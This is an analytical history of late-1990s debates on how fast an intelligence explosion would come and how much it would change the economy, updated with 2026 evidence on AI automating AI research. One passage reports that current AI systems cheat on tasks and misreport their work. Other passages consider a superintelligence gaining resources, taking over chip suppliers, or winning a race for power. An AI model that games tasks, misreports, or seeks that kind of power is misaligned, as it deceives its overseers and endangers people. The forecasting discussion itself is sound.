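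Yudkowsky expected a program to get stuck before it reached the human level, when it could speed up its existing parts but did not understand its own architecture well enough to design new ones. Once it did, he thought it would shoot past the human level without stopping. An AI with all human abilities would already be well beyond human, he thought, because it would also have a computer's speed and accuracy. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov wondering where to put a queen and checking a million moves in a fraction of a second.

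He then raised an objection to his own argument. All people have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might mark a barrier for every kind of mind. His own Algernon's Law made this seem likely, since evolution seems to have stopped there. But genes and the growth of the embryo, rather than people themselves, wire the human brain. Evolution may therefore have reached the limit of its own methods, or of how much food a large brain is worth, and an engineer need not face either limit. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI might remain at the human level while computers doubled in power two or three more times, but for ten years at most.

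The ten years were a guess. His point about human-level AI has lasted better, because AI passed people at some tasks while it was still behind them at others, rather than reaching human level in a single stage.

### Four years, eight years or never

Hanson tried to express Yudkowsky's account in three equations, one each for the growth of power, efficiency and intelligence, and asked why a breakthrough was plausible and not merely possible. Yudkowsky answered on October 1 that any reasonable equation of this kind gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp", because the gains either keep themselves going or peter out. He offered a model in which technology raises intelligence and intelligence speeds up technology, and which reaches infinity in a finite time. But the model did not address Hanson's objection that improvements become harder to find.

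One can add the missing part to his speed calculation of 1996, in which the first doubling takes two years. Let *g* (earlier called *k*) be the work in each doubling divided by the work in the one before, so that each doubling takes *g*/2 times as long as the last. If *g* is less than 2, the infinitely many doublings take

2 ÷ (1 − *g*/2) years.

| *g* | First four doublings, in years | Years until about 1,000 times as fast | Years until infinitely fast |
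|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 | 16 | 40 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 | Never |
| 2.1 | 2, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 | 25 | Never |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | 227 | Never |

Hanson's AI with its list of ideas has a *g* of 2 if each doubling of its speed takes twice as much work as the one before. Every doubling then takes the same amount of time, because the AI is also working twice as fast.

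Yudkowsky was right that values above and below 2 lead to very different futures, but wrong that every curve is flat or sharp. At 1.9 the designers eventually become infinitely fast, while at 2.1 each doubling of their speed takes longer than the last. Yet they become a thousand times faster in 16 years at 1.9 and in 25 years at 2.1, and for the first decade it would be hard to tell which case one was in.

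Hanson also tested the calculation against history, in a post of September 18 among those by Finney and colleagues. The world's population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time for hardware had not shortened to match, as it would have if progress depended on how much thinking all of humanity does. The number of people working on hardware had also grown without the effect that the calculation predicts, and Hanson did not believe that hiring twice as many the next year would halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the calculation only as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a plausible scenario.

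He gave up too easily. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues later estimated that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Chip density doubled about 21 times over that period, so the work per doubling grew by roughly 14% each time, which makes *g* about 1.14. Chips did become harder to design, as Hanson said, but far more slowly than they improved. The doubling time stayed at two years because most of the work still went through human brains, which did not speed up. If designers had sped up along with the chips and never had to wait for a factory, they would have become infinitely fast in less than five years.

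The figure may even be too high. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that economists distinguish two reasons why adding more research yields less and less. One, called "fishing out", is that people have already found the easy ideas. The other, called "stepping on toes", is that researchers duplicate one another's work because there are so many of them. Some of the eighteenfold increase in researchers probably went into duplicated work. Hanson's doubt about hiring twice as many people is also about duplication, and it applies less to designers who think twice as fast, because their number stays the same.

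### A few big insights or many small ones?

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what kind of evidence counted. On September 8 Yudkowsky told the list that an AI would improve in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", and that no comparison with the past could refute this. Evolution had improved humans, he argued, but a seed AI would improve itself, which nothing in nature does. Three days later he wrote that people could either argue about the design of a specific AI or go on "battling analogies", which would never settle anything. He preferred to argue about a design because he had one. Hanson found Yudkowsky's analysis opaque and its assumptions unusual.

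Hanson thought the past offered plenty of evidence on this question. Cultures change themselves by choosing what to teach their children, so in that sense they have always been self-enhancing. Their history included sudden rises in the rate of growth, but no sudden jumps in the level. When modern humans appeared in Europe, for example, their numbers did not increase a hundredfold in a few years.

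Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, also argued that most progress in AI must come from many small insights that take years to pick up. He reasoned that if half a dozen big insights explained most of it, someone could write them all on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else, which was plainly false. He cited the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, whose program EURISKO improved its own rules of thumb. Lenat had concluded from it that the big ideas were mostly known and that progress now meant collecting small pieces of knowledge. He went on to build CYC, an enormous hand-made collection of common-sense facts.

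Yudkowsky wrote the page that evening. He described five advances in AI in one line each, and pointed out that the idea behind general relativity also fits into two sentences, though they take years to understand. For neural networks, he wrote that many small, trainable elements should catch a pattern that nobody has programmed explicitly. He argued that "Lenat's wrong" because CYC had failed at its major goals.

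The comparison with relativity is a fair answer to Hanson's test, since an insight can be short and still be hard to use. But the years of study needed to use it consist largely of small insights, so the comparison doesn't settle the argument.

John Clark, another member of the list, asked what would happen if AI did need a billion small insights but someone started finding them astronomically faster. Hanson agreed that AIs would find them faster if everything else stayed equal, and said the dispute was about how much faster, and whether everything else would stay equal. Clark had seen that the size of the insights doesn't determine *g*. Their size matters more for a race, because one team can keep a single large insight to itself, while no team is likely to find all of a billion small ones.

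In his last attempt, Yudkowsky imagined physics without differences in ability among physicists. Human science moves steadily, he wrote, because it has many ordinary researchers and an occasional genius who gets it past an obstacle, while an AI has only one level of intelligence. If all physicists were equally intelligent, they would not discover Newton's gravity until they were all Newtons, and would then be stuck until they were all Einsteins. He compared the AI to a climber whose arms grow a little with each rung of a ladder. A climber who can't reach the next rung after a few tries will probably stay there until a human gives them a push. Hanson replied that the humans who help the AI also try their best ideas first.

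The picture doesn't fit how AI developed. Companies run thousands of copies of many different models alongside human researchers, and together they are at least as varied as a physics department.

But the one-page list has done surprisingly well. In the same discussion, Peter McCluskey remarked that people had worked on neural networks since the 1940s and could still hardly prove that they had helped. All the leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, and none grew out of CYC. These systems needed far more computing power than anyone had in 1998. Hanson had allowed for this when he wrote that some big wins have to wait until computers are powerful enough to test them.

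Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the recent progress in software may come from better training data, and that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more as models grow. If so, a few large ideas mattered more than Hanson expected, but their benefits came gradually as companies bought more chips. In a 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, Hanson still held that innovation consists mostly of many small advances, and that no academic field advances in large lumps, as measured by citations. By then he and Yudkowsky had repeated the whole argument on a blog, and the resulting book includes Yudkowsky's "Hard Takeoff" and Hanson's "I Heart Cyc".

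### Very fast insects

Chislenko thought that people overrated computing power. If programmers can imitate the intelligence of a small insect today, and in forty years have computers with a million times the memory and speed, all they will get, he wrote, is "a lot of very fast insects". To get anything better they would need better design methods, which slow humans would have to invent or computers would have to evolve. Evolving them could also be slow, because each trial takes time when the program has to steer a spaceship, and failed trials would be dangerous in a nuclear power plant.

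Chislenko also distrusted extrapolating growth curves. He and his son once calculated when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. A child who grows from half a meter to a meter by age five would be four meters tall at fifteen. Chislenko noticed that people had first extrapolated population, then switched to energy use when population growth slowed. When growth in energy use slowed too, they switched to expansion into space, and before that could slow, to computer speed and memory. He suspected that people always pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, because that is when it is growing most impressively.

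The population curve is a good example of his point. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a formula to two thousand years of population figures. The formula gave an infinite population on November 13, 2026, when the world had about 8.3 billion people.

Vinge admitted that people do behave as Chislenko described, but thought there was an independent reason to single out computing, which was its plausible connection with superhuman intelligence. More people or more energy would not by themselves design better people or better energy sources. He was right about the connection. Since 2012, programmers have repeatedly made neural networks larger and trained them on more data, and the new networks could do new kinds of things, such as writing programs, instead of doing the old ones faster. Chislenko was also right that this needed a better design method, but insects were a poor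 guide to what would happen once people had one.

Vinge took the possibility of failure more seriously than most of his admirers did. He imagined that it was 2050, the Singularity had not happened, and he had to write an essay on why this had been obvious all along. He would blame complexity. The year 2000 bug, then still to come, would be the first famous case of large computer systems being "nibbled to death by rats", and each attempt at a bigger system would end in a bigger fiasco. Analysts in this imagined 2050 would explain the failures with something like Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, a rule about the effectiveness of software. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true or say how to measure that effectiveness.

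Still, one can put the rule into the speed calculation. Each doubling of the hardware now adds a fixed amount to the designers' ability, which grows as 1, 2, 3, 4 instead of 1, 2, 4, 8. If every doubling takes the same work, the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months and 6 months. They keep getting shorter, but so slowly that the total time has no limit, and the designers never become infinitely fast. If the work grows by any constant percentage, it eventually grows faster than their ability. At the 14% found in the history of chips, the doublings get shorter until the eighth and longer from then on. Murphy's Counterpoint thus lowers the threshold for *g* from 2 to 1. Chip design was well below the old threshold but is above the new one, so it no longer leads to an explosion.

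That helps explain why Vinge, in the ranking of outcomes he sent the list that September, put a very hard takeoff first and no Singularity at all second. The feedback is very strong if software keeps up with hardware and almost absent otherwise. He ranked the gentler routes below both, although he wrote that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one. His four most likely outcomes did not include a gradual rise of AI over many years.

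Vinge suggested that another sign that the Singularity was coming would be that the most effective research groups were no longer short of scientists and engineers.

### AI research in 2026

This has begun to happen at the companies that build AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) collect the evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers from the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few percent of the approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. In 2023 the best systems could handle research tasks that take an expert seconds. The best systems now handle tasks that take hours to days,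 and if the trend continues, they will manage projects of several months by mid-2028.

The systems also cheat on tasks, misreport what they have done and sometimes need people to intervene. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails at some debugging problems that experienced researchers solve in hours or days.

Such percentages make AI's effect on the speed of research look larger than it is. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only 35% faster. At 90% it would be ten times as fast and at 99% a hundred times, so most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks. Chan and colleagues judge that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to start an explosion, but that the newest systems are probably getting close. Progress in recent years has been rapid but mostly steady. In 1998 Yudkowsky told the list that, with a computer as powerful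 as the brain and the resources of a Manhattan Project, he could build an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within five years. He said the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. The AI industry now spends a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program did together, but so far there has been no sudden leap of the kind he predicted.

People have since tried to answer Hanson's question with measurements. Economists describe the returns to research with a number *r*, roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and fades when it is below. This is the same threshold as before, because *g* equals 2 to the power 1/*r*. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) give central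 estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. These correspond to a *g* of 1.78 and 1.44, both on the explosive side. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation.

Ho and Whitfill warn that the data behind such estimates are flawed. Companies usually hire more researchers and buy more computers at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced an improvement. The lower estimate is also close enough to 1 that a moderate error would change the prediction from an explosion to a slowdown.

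Shortages of computing power or data could easily get in the way. AI systems doing research need computers for experiments as well as for thinking. If the experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows whether they have to, since small experiments already predict some of what happens at large scale. The supply of text on the internet will also grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the present pace. But in programming and mathematics, AI systems can learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the results.

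Ord calls the time an AI takes to build its successor the generation time. Training the largest models can take three months or more. He proves that progress can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough. A minimum generation time therefore rules out Yudkowsky's infinity, however much each AI improves on the last, but progress can still be so much faster than exponential that people living through it would hardly notice the difference. Suppose a generation always takes three months, and the factor by which efficiency is multiplied is squared each time, going from 2 to 4, 16 and 256. After one year the software is 32,768 times as efficient.

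Ord also points out that these models are about efficiency, not intelligence. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, or run them faster, so he calls the result a labour explosion. He regards this as a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on becoming smarter. Once AIs match the best human researchers at today's running costs, a single company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of such researchers, compared with the few thousand people the company employs now.

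More had considered this case in 1998. He thought a handful of very fast human-level minds would make little difference, and that millions of them working together would bring "impressively swift improvements, but not a radical discontinuity". He may be right, but only if millions of researchers who can experiment on their own programs fail to find the better ideas about intelligence that he thought were missing.

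## Would the rest of the world change overnight?

More doubted that a superintelligence would appear suddenly, but he expected even one that did to change the world gradually. In his comment for Hanson's 1998 debate, he questioned a second assumption of Vinge's, that everything would change within hours, days or at most a few weeks of the first superhuman mind. He thought computer scientists made this assumption more readily than economists. He predicted a Surge instead, in which progress would speed up greatly but without a sudden jump. The disagreement mattered to anyone who hoped to upload first, because a few months' lead is worth much less if the world takes decades to change.

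### Money, experiments and other people

More wrote that he looked forward to becoming a superintelligence, but didn't think he could change the world single-handedly. He would need plenty of money and time to run experiments and wait for the results. He would also need people, companies and other machines to turn his plans into physical things, and would mostly have to work at their pace. He therefore thought that one superintelligence, or even a few, would matter little beside billions of people with ever better computers. He thought the most likely superintelligence was a closer combination of people and machines. This could spread quickly and speed things up a good deal more, but he didn't think it would amount to a Singularity.

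Much of the work of developing a vaccine isn't thinking. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it eleven months later. Manufacturing it and testing it on 30,000 volunteers took most of the time in between. A superintelligence that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved two days. But a vaccine normally takes about ten years, and governments and companies cut out most of the delay when they wanted this one badly. They might do the same for a superintelligence that offered to cure cancer.

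Money would probably be a smaller obstacle than Max More thought. If a mind reasoned much better than any human, it could earn money online and pay people to do its physical work. It would need enough willing suppliers, but not the cooperation of society as a whole, which would be much harder to get.

More developed the idea in his 2002 conversation with Kurzweil. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved in the mid-1990s, because companies first had to reorganize. In a Surge, people could be at different stages on the way to becoming posthuman, and he thought it fairly likely that they would conquer aging before they became superintelligent. Kurzweil answered that two world wars and the Great Depression had hardly slowed technology, and that legal and ethical obstacles were like stones in a river. But he accepted the word "surge",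 because exponential growth never becomes infinite.

They differed more over the economy. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited*, Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the economy "wants" to grow faster than the 3.5% a year that policymakers then treated as its limit. American growth has averaged about 2% a year since.

In *Singularity and Surge Scenarios* (2009), More ranked five possible futures by their rate of change: a return to older technology, a standstill, steady linear progress, a Surge and a Singularity. Each could come about freely or under central direction. In a Surge, progress is exponential overall but sometimes slows before speeding up again. He wrote that slow adoption, money already spent on old equipment, activists and regulation, among other things, might hold it back, and gave nuclear power in the United States as an example. Three years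 later he complained that the Singularity seemed "a little bit too 'singular'", since it assumed that many technologies would all take off at the same pace. *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quotes him as expecting a Surge that might trail off.

Nuclear power is a good example of how quickly a technology spreads when it needs large buildings and permits. Software can spread much faster because its users don't have to wait for a plant to be built. ChatGPT had about 100 million users two months after its release.

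### "A simple resistive term"

The physicist and science-fiction writer Gregory Benford made a related objection in the same debate. He wrote that any singularity becomes non-singular if one adds "a simple resistive term" to the equation, and that the real world always has such a term.

Suppose something grows at a rate equal to the square of its size, starting from a size of 1:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*².

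Its size becomes infinite at time 1. If resistance takes away a hundredth of the cube of the size, the equation becomes

d*x*/d*t* = *x*² − 0.01*x*³,

and growth stops when the size reaches 100. But resistance doesn't always have this effect. If it takes away only half of the size itself, growth still becomes infinite, at time 1.4 instead of 1. The resistance has to increase faster than the growth does. Even then, the limit might be high enough that people living through the change would notice no difference.

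Benford was thinking of physical obstacles such as broken equipment, power failures and shortages. He thought that if a small group did disappear beyond everyone else's view, most of humanity would barely notice. The group would still have to protect itself from people who envied it, and could command physical power only by dealing with them.

Vinge was curious what form the resistance would take, but thought superhumans "would soon have their own infrastructure" and wouldn't depend much on those who stayed behind. Somebody would still have to build their first factory with existing equipment. A modern chip factory takes about three years to build, and only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Superhumans who wanted to make their own chips would at first have to buy from ASML or take it over. Their independence might come soon by historical standards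 and still leave others several years to react.

### The moon landing as a thought

More and Benford pictured a superintelligence among slower people, but Damien Sullivan thought companies and markets were already superhuman. In one of the posts by Finney and colleagues, he described the market as an ocean of minds that exchange thoughts and desires through language, writing and prices. Parts of this ocean sometimes join to do something no individual could, such as forming a huge war machine in the 1940s and sending people to the moon in the 1960s. Both organizations dissolved once they had done their work. A chief executive may have an ordinary brain, but acts on information that thousands of others have processed.

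Sullivan argued that joining brains directly would transform the lives of the people involved but change this process little. Training would cost less, and finding exactly the right thinker for a job would be easier. An economist might notice only "a modest increase in GNP" even if humans dissolved into a soup of thinking abilities.

If Sullivan was right, a new superintelligence would have to outdo whole companies and countries, which is much harder than outdoing any one person. But adding people doesn't always make a better mind. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. The game lasted four months, and Kasparov won. Companies can also make bigger mistakes than any one person could. Sullivan's examples of large structures forming in 1998 were the satellite networks Iridium and Teledesic.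 Iridium went bankrupt the following year, and Teledesic gave up in 2002 without offering a service.

### The slow mode and the fast mode

A few months before the debate, Hanson (1998) asked in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* what a technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow as fast as computing power, which doubled about every two years.

His model starts from how much people are willing to invest. They want a return of

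*r* = *p* + *g*,

where *p* is their impatience and *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person. Growth matters because people who expect to be richer next year have less reason to save for it. Hanson put *p* at about 3% a year, which halves the value of something in 23 years. He thought evolution explained this figure, since a child, who comes a generation later, shares only half of a parent's genes. With *g* at 2%, people want a return of 5%.

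The economy as a whole grows by *g* plus *n*, the growth in population. This must equal the share of wealth that people invest, *s*, times the total return on it, *A*. Investors keep only a fraction *i* of that return, because other people copy their inventions or benefit in other ways. So *r* = *i* × *A*, and therefore

*s*/*i* = (*g* + *n*) / (*p* + *g*).

As long as population grows by less than 3% a year, *s*/*i* can approach 100% but never reach it. With population growing by 1.4% a year, as it did in 1995, the formula gives:

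| Growth per person | Return people want | *s*/*i* | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 68% | 21 years |
| 7% | 10% | 84% | 9 years |
| 17% | 20% | 92% | 4 years |
| 97% | 100% | 98% | 1 year |

The first row is the slow mode, in which people's impatience limits investment. When technology creates more good projects, people mostly invest more, and returns rise only a little. The last row is the fast mode, in which people already invest almost as much of the world's wealth as they can, so better technology mainly raises returns and growth.

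Hanson estimated *s*/*i* at 13% in 1750, 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. If it kept rising at that rate, it would approach 100% in about 2150, a century and a half after he wrote. He called this only a possibility and warned that his figure for 1750 was very crude.

The trend has since reversed, moving the world away from the fast mode on this measure. In the mid-2020s, output per person was growing by about 2% a year and population by about 0.9%, which makes *s*/*i* 58%, the level that a straight line between Hanson's estimates gives for 1945. Population growth has slowed, and growth in output per person has not risen to make up for it.

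### Free electricity

A new technology might bring the switch forward, but Hanson thought it would have to be extraordinary, because investors race one another. A project becomes more attractive each year as technology improves, but if an investor waits for the best moment, someone else will start first. Investors therefore start as soon as they expect an ordinary return, and the race uses up the extra profit. Microsoft's control of the PC's operating system, for example, was worth a fortune, but many companies had spent heavily in the contest to get it.

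A technology that makes some projects very productive may therefore leave growth unchanged. To speed up the whole economy, it has to raise the return on the worst project still considered worth doing. That means improving almost every kind of capital, including land, machines, skills, distribution and regulatory approval, because any kind it leaves out becomes a bottleneck. Hanson pointed out that even free electricity would do little for the economy at first, since most of what customers pay covers delivery.

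He added the condition that investments must, on balance, do outsiders some good. If *i* were more than 1, investors would gain partly at other people's expense, and *s*/*i* could not get near 100% even if people invested everything they had. No technology so far had met all these conditions, and he asked anyone who believed that one would to explain why in ordinary economic terms.

Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson himself offered such an explanation, based on machines that can do most human mental work, even if they are no smarter than people. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so cheap machine workers would affect nearly everything. Factories could make them much faster than parents can raise children, and computers get cheaper much faster than the economy grows.

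Hanson also estimated that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years while people hunted and gathered, and that the economy doubled every 900 years once they farmed and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Growth therefore sped up about 250 times in the first transition and 60 times in the second. He concluded that after a similar jump the economy would double every week to a month, but he seems to have miscalculated, because 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months.

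Two transitions are very little evidence for a third, and they don't show how large it would be. Still, Hanson's two papers are consistent, since in 1998 he said what a technology would need to do and in 2008 he named one that might do it. His answer to the question in the first paper's title now depends on when machines can replace human workers in general, no longer on the slow trend toward 2150.

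### Social shear

The 1998 model also explains why Hanson had resisted Finney's argument that faster processors would speed up growth. If every calculation takes half as long, some kinds of production become cheaper and output rises once. The economy then keeps growing at its old rate from a higher level. Growth itself speeds up only if the faster computers keep making further improvements come sooner, as when a chip helps to design the next one.

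Finney replied that economic growth might be the wrong thing to measure. Laboratories might produce new ideas much faster than society could adopt them, because people are conservative and have already paid for their existing machines. He called the result "social shear", in which some people would push ahead as fast as they could, others would hang back, and others would try to hold society together. Hanson answered that there had always been far more ideas than anyone could carry out, and that the speed at which people absorb change had long limited growth.

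Hanson's reply is right about the average, but Finney was worried about the gaps between people. Average growth can look modest while a few people get very far ahead, especially if they gain speed of thought and don't need to sell it. A slow economy is therefore only partial evidence that nobody is close to becoming a Power.

### Sixty-eight billion in ten hours

Those who expected an overnight change relied on nanotechnology to remove the physical delays. Yudkowsky told the list in September 1998 that he understood nanotechnology only as an amateur and accepted on Drexler's authority that "fast infrastructures" existed. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler had illustrated the idea with a machine that builds a copy of itself in a thousand seconds. If each copy does the same, the number of machines doubles 36 times in ten hours, and one machine becomes 68 billion. In less than two days the machines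 would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of materials first.

A superintelligence with such machines would need no suppliers, construction workers or chip factories. Max More had allowed for this possibility, writing that physical changes would take time "unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics appear before the superintelligence".

In his comment, Bostrom considered what would happen if only nanotechnology or only superintelligence existed. With nanotechnology alone, progress would be very fast by today's standards, but people would still have to design all the complicated things they wanted to build, and he thought it would take several years before nanotechnology made most products. With superintelligence alone, nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer within days, but there might still be a singularity, because thoughts and experiences could change radically without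 much change in the physical world. He expected either technology to lead to the other fairly soon.

In 2008 Hanson dismissed nanotechnology, arguing that it would only cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of the American economy. That is a good reason to expect no explosive growth from nanotechnology alone, because human labor would still limit it. But if superintelligent machines arrived at the same time and replaced the workers, his argument would fail, and so would More's argument from the slowness of physical work.

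As of December 2026, there is still no machine like Drexler's. People who now expect AI to transform the economy expect it to happen through more ordinary machines. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* describes Altman's 2025 forecast of several feedback loops, in which AI speeds up research, leading to better AI and to robots that build the infrastructure for still more AI. Altman suggested that people might have to build the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, after which the robots could run the mines, trucks and factories that make more of them. If their number then doubled every year, there would be a billion after ten years. That would be one of the fastest changes in history, but Drexler's replicators would have to multiply about two thousand times faster to do the same in two days.

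Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that an intelligence explosion will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. This is now a fairly typical forecast among people who expect very fast change. Progress would run at more than ten times its usual speed, but there would be no moment at which all the old rules stopped applying, so More could have called it a Surge.

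### "So far we have seen no sign"

More returned to the subject in 2025 with the first two parts of a series in his newsletter, "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in August. He had not published a third part by April 2026.

In the June essay, he argued again that economic, organizational and psychological obstacles would slow the effects of AI, and added that countries would regulate it differently. He pointed out that software for sharing sales leads works only if salespeople trust one another enough to give up their own. He also used electricity as an example. American factories began to install electric motors in the 1880s, but by 1920 the motors supplied only about half of the factories' mechanical power. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they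 gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work.

This is a better guide to how existing companies will use AI than to how long the economy will take to change. A new company can organize itself around AI from its first day and take customers from the old ones. But it still needs customers, licenses and buildings, so it can shorten the delay but not eliminate it.

The August essay distinguished accelerating change from an intelligence explosion and from a prediction horizon. More wanted to know whether people could keep the first and avoid the other two. A reader doubted that change was accelerating at all, writing that American productivity rose by 110% from 1950 to 1985 but by only 79% from 1985 to 2020. That is a fall from about 2.1% a year to 1.7%. The reader also claimed, wrongly, that productivity grew faster in the earlier of any two neighboring periods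 of equal length since 1950. It grew considerably faster from 1995 to 2005 than in the previous ten years, because companies had finally learned to use their computers, as More had said in 2002.

More appears to have written a reply agreeing that economic growth was not accelerating, but noting that many people expect the Singularity to break the trend, so steady past growth doesn't refute them. According to the reply, AI might change the picture, "but so far we have seen no sign".

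Studies of people at work do find that AI makes them more productive. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues followed about 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15% more problems an hour. But the gains are much smaller across whole occupations. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 2023 and 2024 and compared their answers with official records. People who used chatbots saved about 3% of their working time on average, and the chatbots had hardly any effect on earnings or hours. If half of all workers saved 3% of their time and used it productively, there would be a one-time rise in output of 1.5%. Spread over three years, that is half a percentage point a year, which is easy to miss because productivity growth varies by more than that from year to year.

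Those workers had chatbots that answered questions, whereas today's AI systems can complete long tasks by themselves. The Danish figures therefore probably understate how much AI can raise productivity now. They are better evidence for More's point that a capability can exist for some time before it changes the economy.

Spending on AI has so far affected the economy more than using it has. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, although it was only about 4% of the economy. This figure exaggerates the contribution, because much of the equipment came from abroad and economists subtract imports when they calculate growth. It also doesn't measure productivity, since building data centers adds to growth whether or not they turn out to be useful.

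The world economy still grows by about 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in a little over two decades. This fits More's view well, but it fits just as well with the view that an explosion will begin only when machines can replace people at nearly everything. In Hanson's account, too, growth stays ordinary until machines can do most of the work.

### A smaller prize

The value of a lead depends on how fast everyone else is improving. Suppose one group is a year ahead of the world. If the world's abilities double every 15 years, the group is about 5% better than everyone else. If they double every year, it is twice as good. If they double every month, it is 4,096 times as good.

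Den Otter's club could not ignore the rest of the world even if each of its thousand members did the work of 4,096 people. Together they would match about four million people, roughly the population of Croatia, on a planet of more than eight billion. They could copy themselves, but they would have to get the computers from somebody. They could still be very dangerous if they had a weapon that nobody could stop, but otherwise they would have to trade for most of what they wanted.

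The belief in an overnight change may itself be dangerous. In his reply to Sandberg, Vinge imagined two countries, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good. They spied on each other, and in the final hours both took enormous risks to be first. Vinge thought this might cause human extinction. If both governments had expected a Surge, neither would have had much reason to take those risks to finish a few hours earlier.

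In a Surge, latecomers would have time to see what the first uploads were like, pass laws about them, and join them if the procedure worked. They still wouldn't be safe, since people can lose their income and influence gradually. Den Otter thought he had to upload first because he expected the first Power to rule everyone else from the start, which it couldn't do in a Surge.

For many Extropians, the deadline would then be their own death. In 2002, More's best guess was that people would become posthuman around the middle of the century, when he would be in his 80s or 90s, and he said he hoped this was too pessimistic. Someone who was 50 during the debate with Vinge would be 102 in 2050. They would need uploading or a cure for aging to arrive before they died, but they wouldn't need to be the first to use it.

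## Was the world after the Singularity unknowable, and was belief in it religious?

A Surge would give people time to study the first superintelligences and plan around them. Vinge had often said that nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity. If he was right, such plans would be worthless, and nobody could tell whether uploading first would save them or kill them. His critics, several of them Extropians, thought people could predict quite a lot. Some added that a future nobody was allowed to examine had started to resemble the religious idea of heaven.

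### Mark Twain and the goldfish

The idea that the world after the Singularity was unknowable began as a problem for novelists. In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to extrapolate from real technology, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set stories about superhuman civilizations millions of years ahead, but their extrapolations now put such civilizations a few decades away, and a writer can't invent convincing thoughts for a character far cleverer than the writer. In *Vernor Vinge*, a 2003 interview, Blaschke asked him how he coped with this. He said a disaster could set a story's civilization back technologically. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, he had instead divided the galaxy into Zones, some of which limit progress.

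Vinge soon applied the wall to everyone. In a *Wired* interview from about 1995, reproduced in Kelly's *Singular Visionary* (2010), he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Two years later, in a passage More quotes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he explained how this differed from earlier progress. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to 1997, someone could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, and he would probably love it. A goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless", and the Singularity would leave people in the goldfish's position.

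Hanson replied in his comment for the 1998 debate that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly at all. Humans have language, in which they can state almost any claim, and sciences of mind that cover animals and computers as well as themselves. He therefore expected them to understand the general nature of minds far more capable than their own. They might need new concepts, but he saw no reason why they couldn't learn them, since researchers had learned a great deal about quantum computers in just a few years. Although one person can hold only so much in their head, groups already run systems that no single member understands.

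Understanding a mind's general nature is not enough to predict its actions. A weaker chess player can't predict every move of a stronger one, because anyone who could do that could play just as well by making those moves. But the weaker player can confidently predict who will win. Yudkowsky later used chess to explain how people might foresee the result a smarter mind is aiming for without foreseeing the steps. Hanson's argument makes it plausible that people could learn a superintelligence's goals. It helps much less with predicting the steps, which people would need to anticipate to stop it.

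### What a butterfly knows about people

Finney took the comparison with animals more literally in one of the posts he and his colleagues wrote. He pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything, so it means little to say they don't understand people. But their instincts amount to a model of the world, and one can ask whether that model predicts people well enough for an insect's purposes. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, some of whom would try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived around people for thousands of years. Finney concluded that humans might likewise predict some simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

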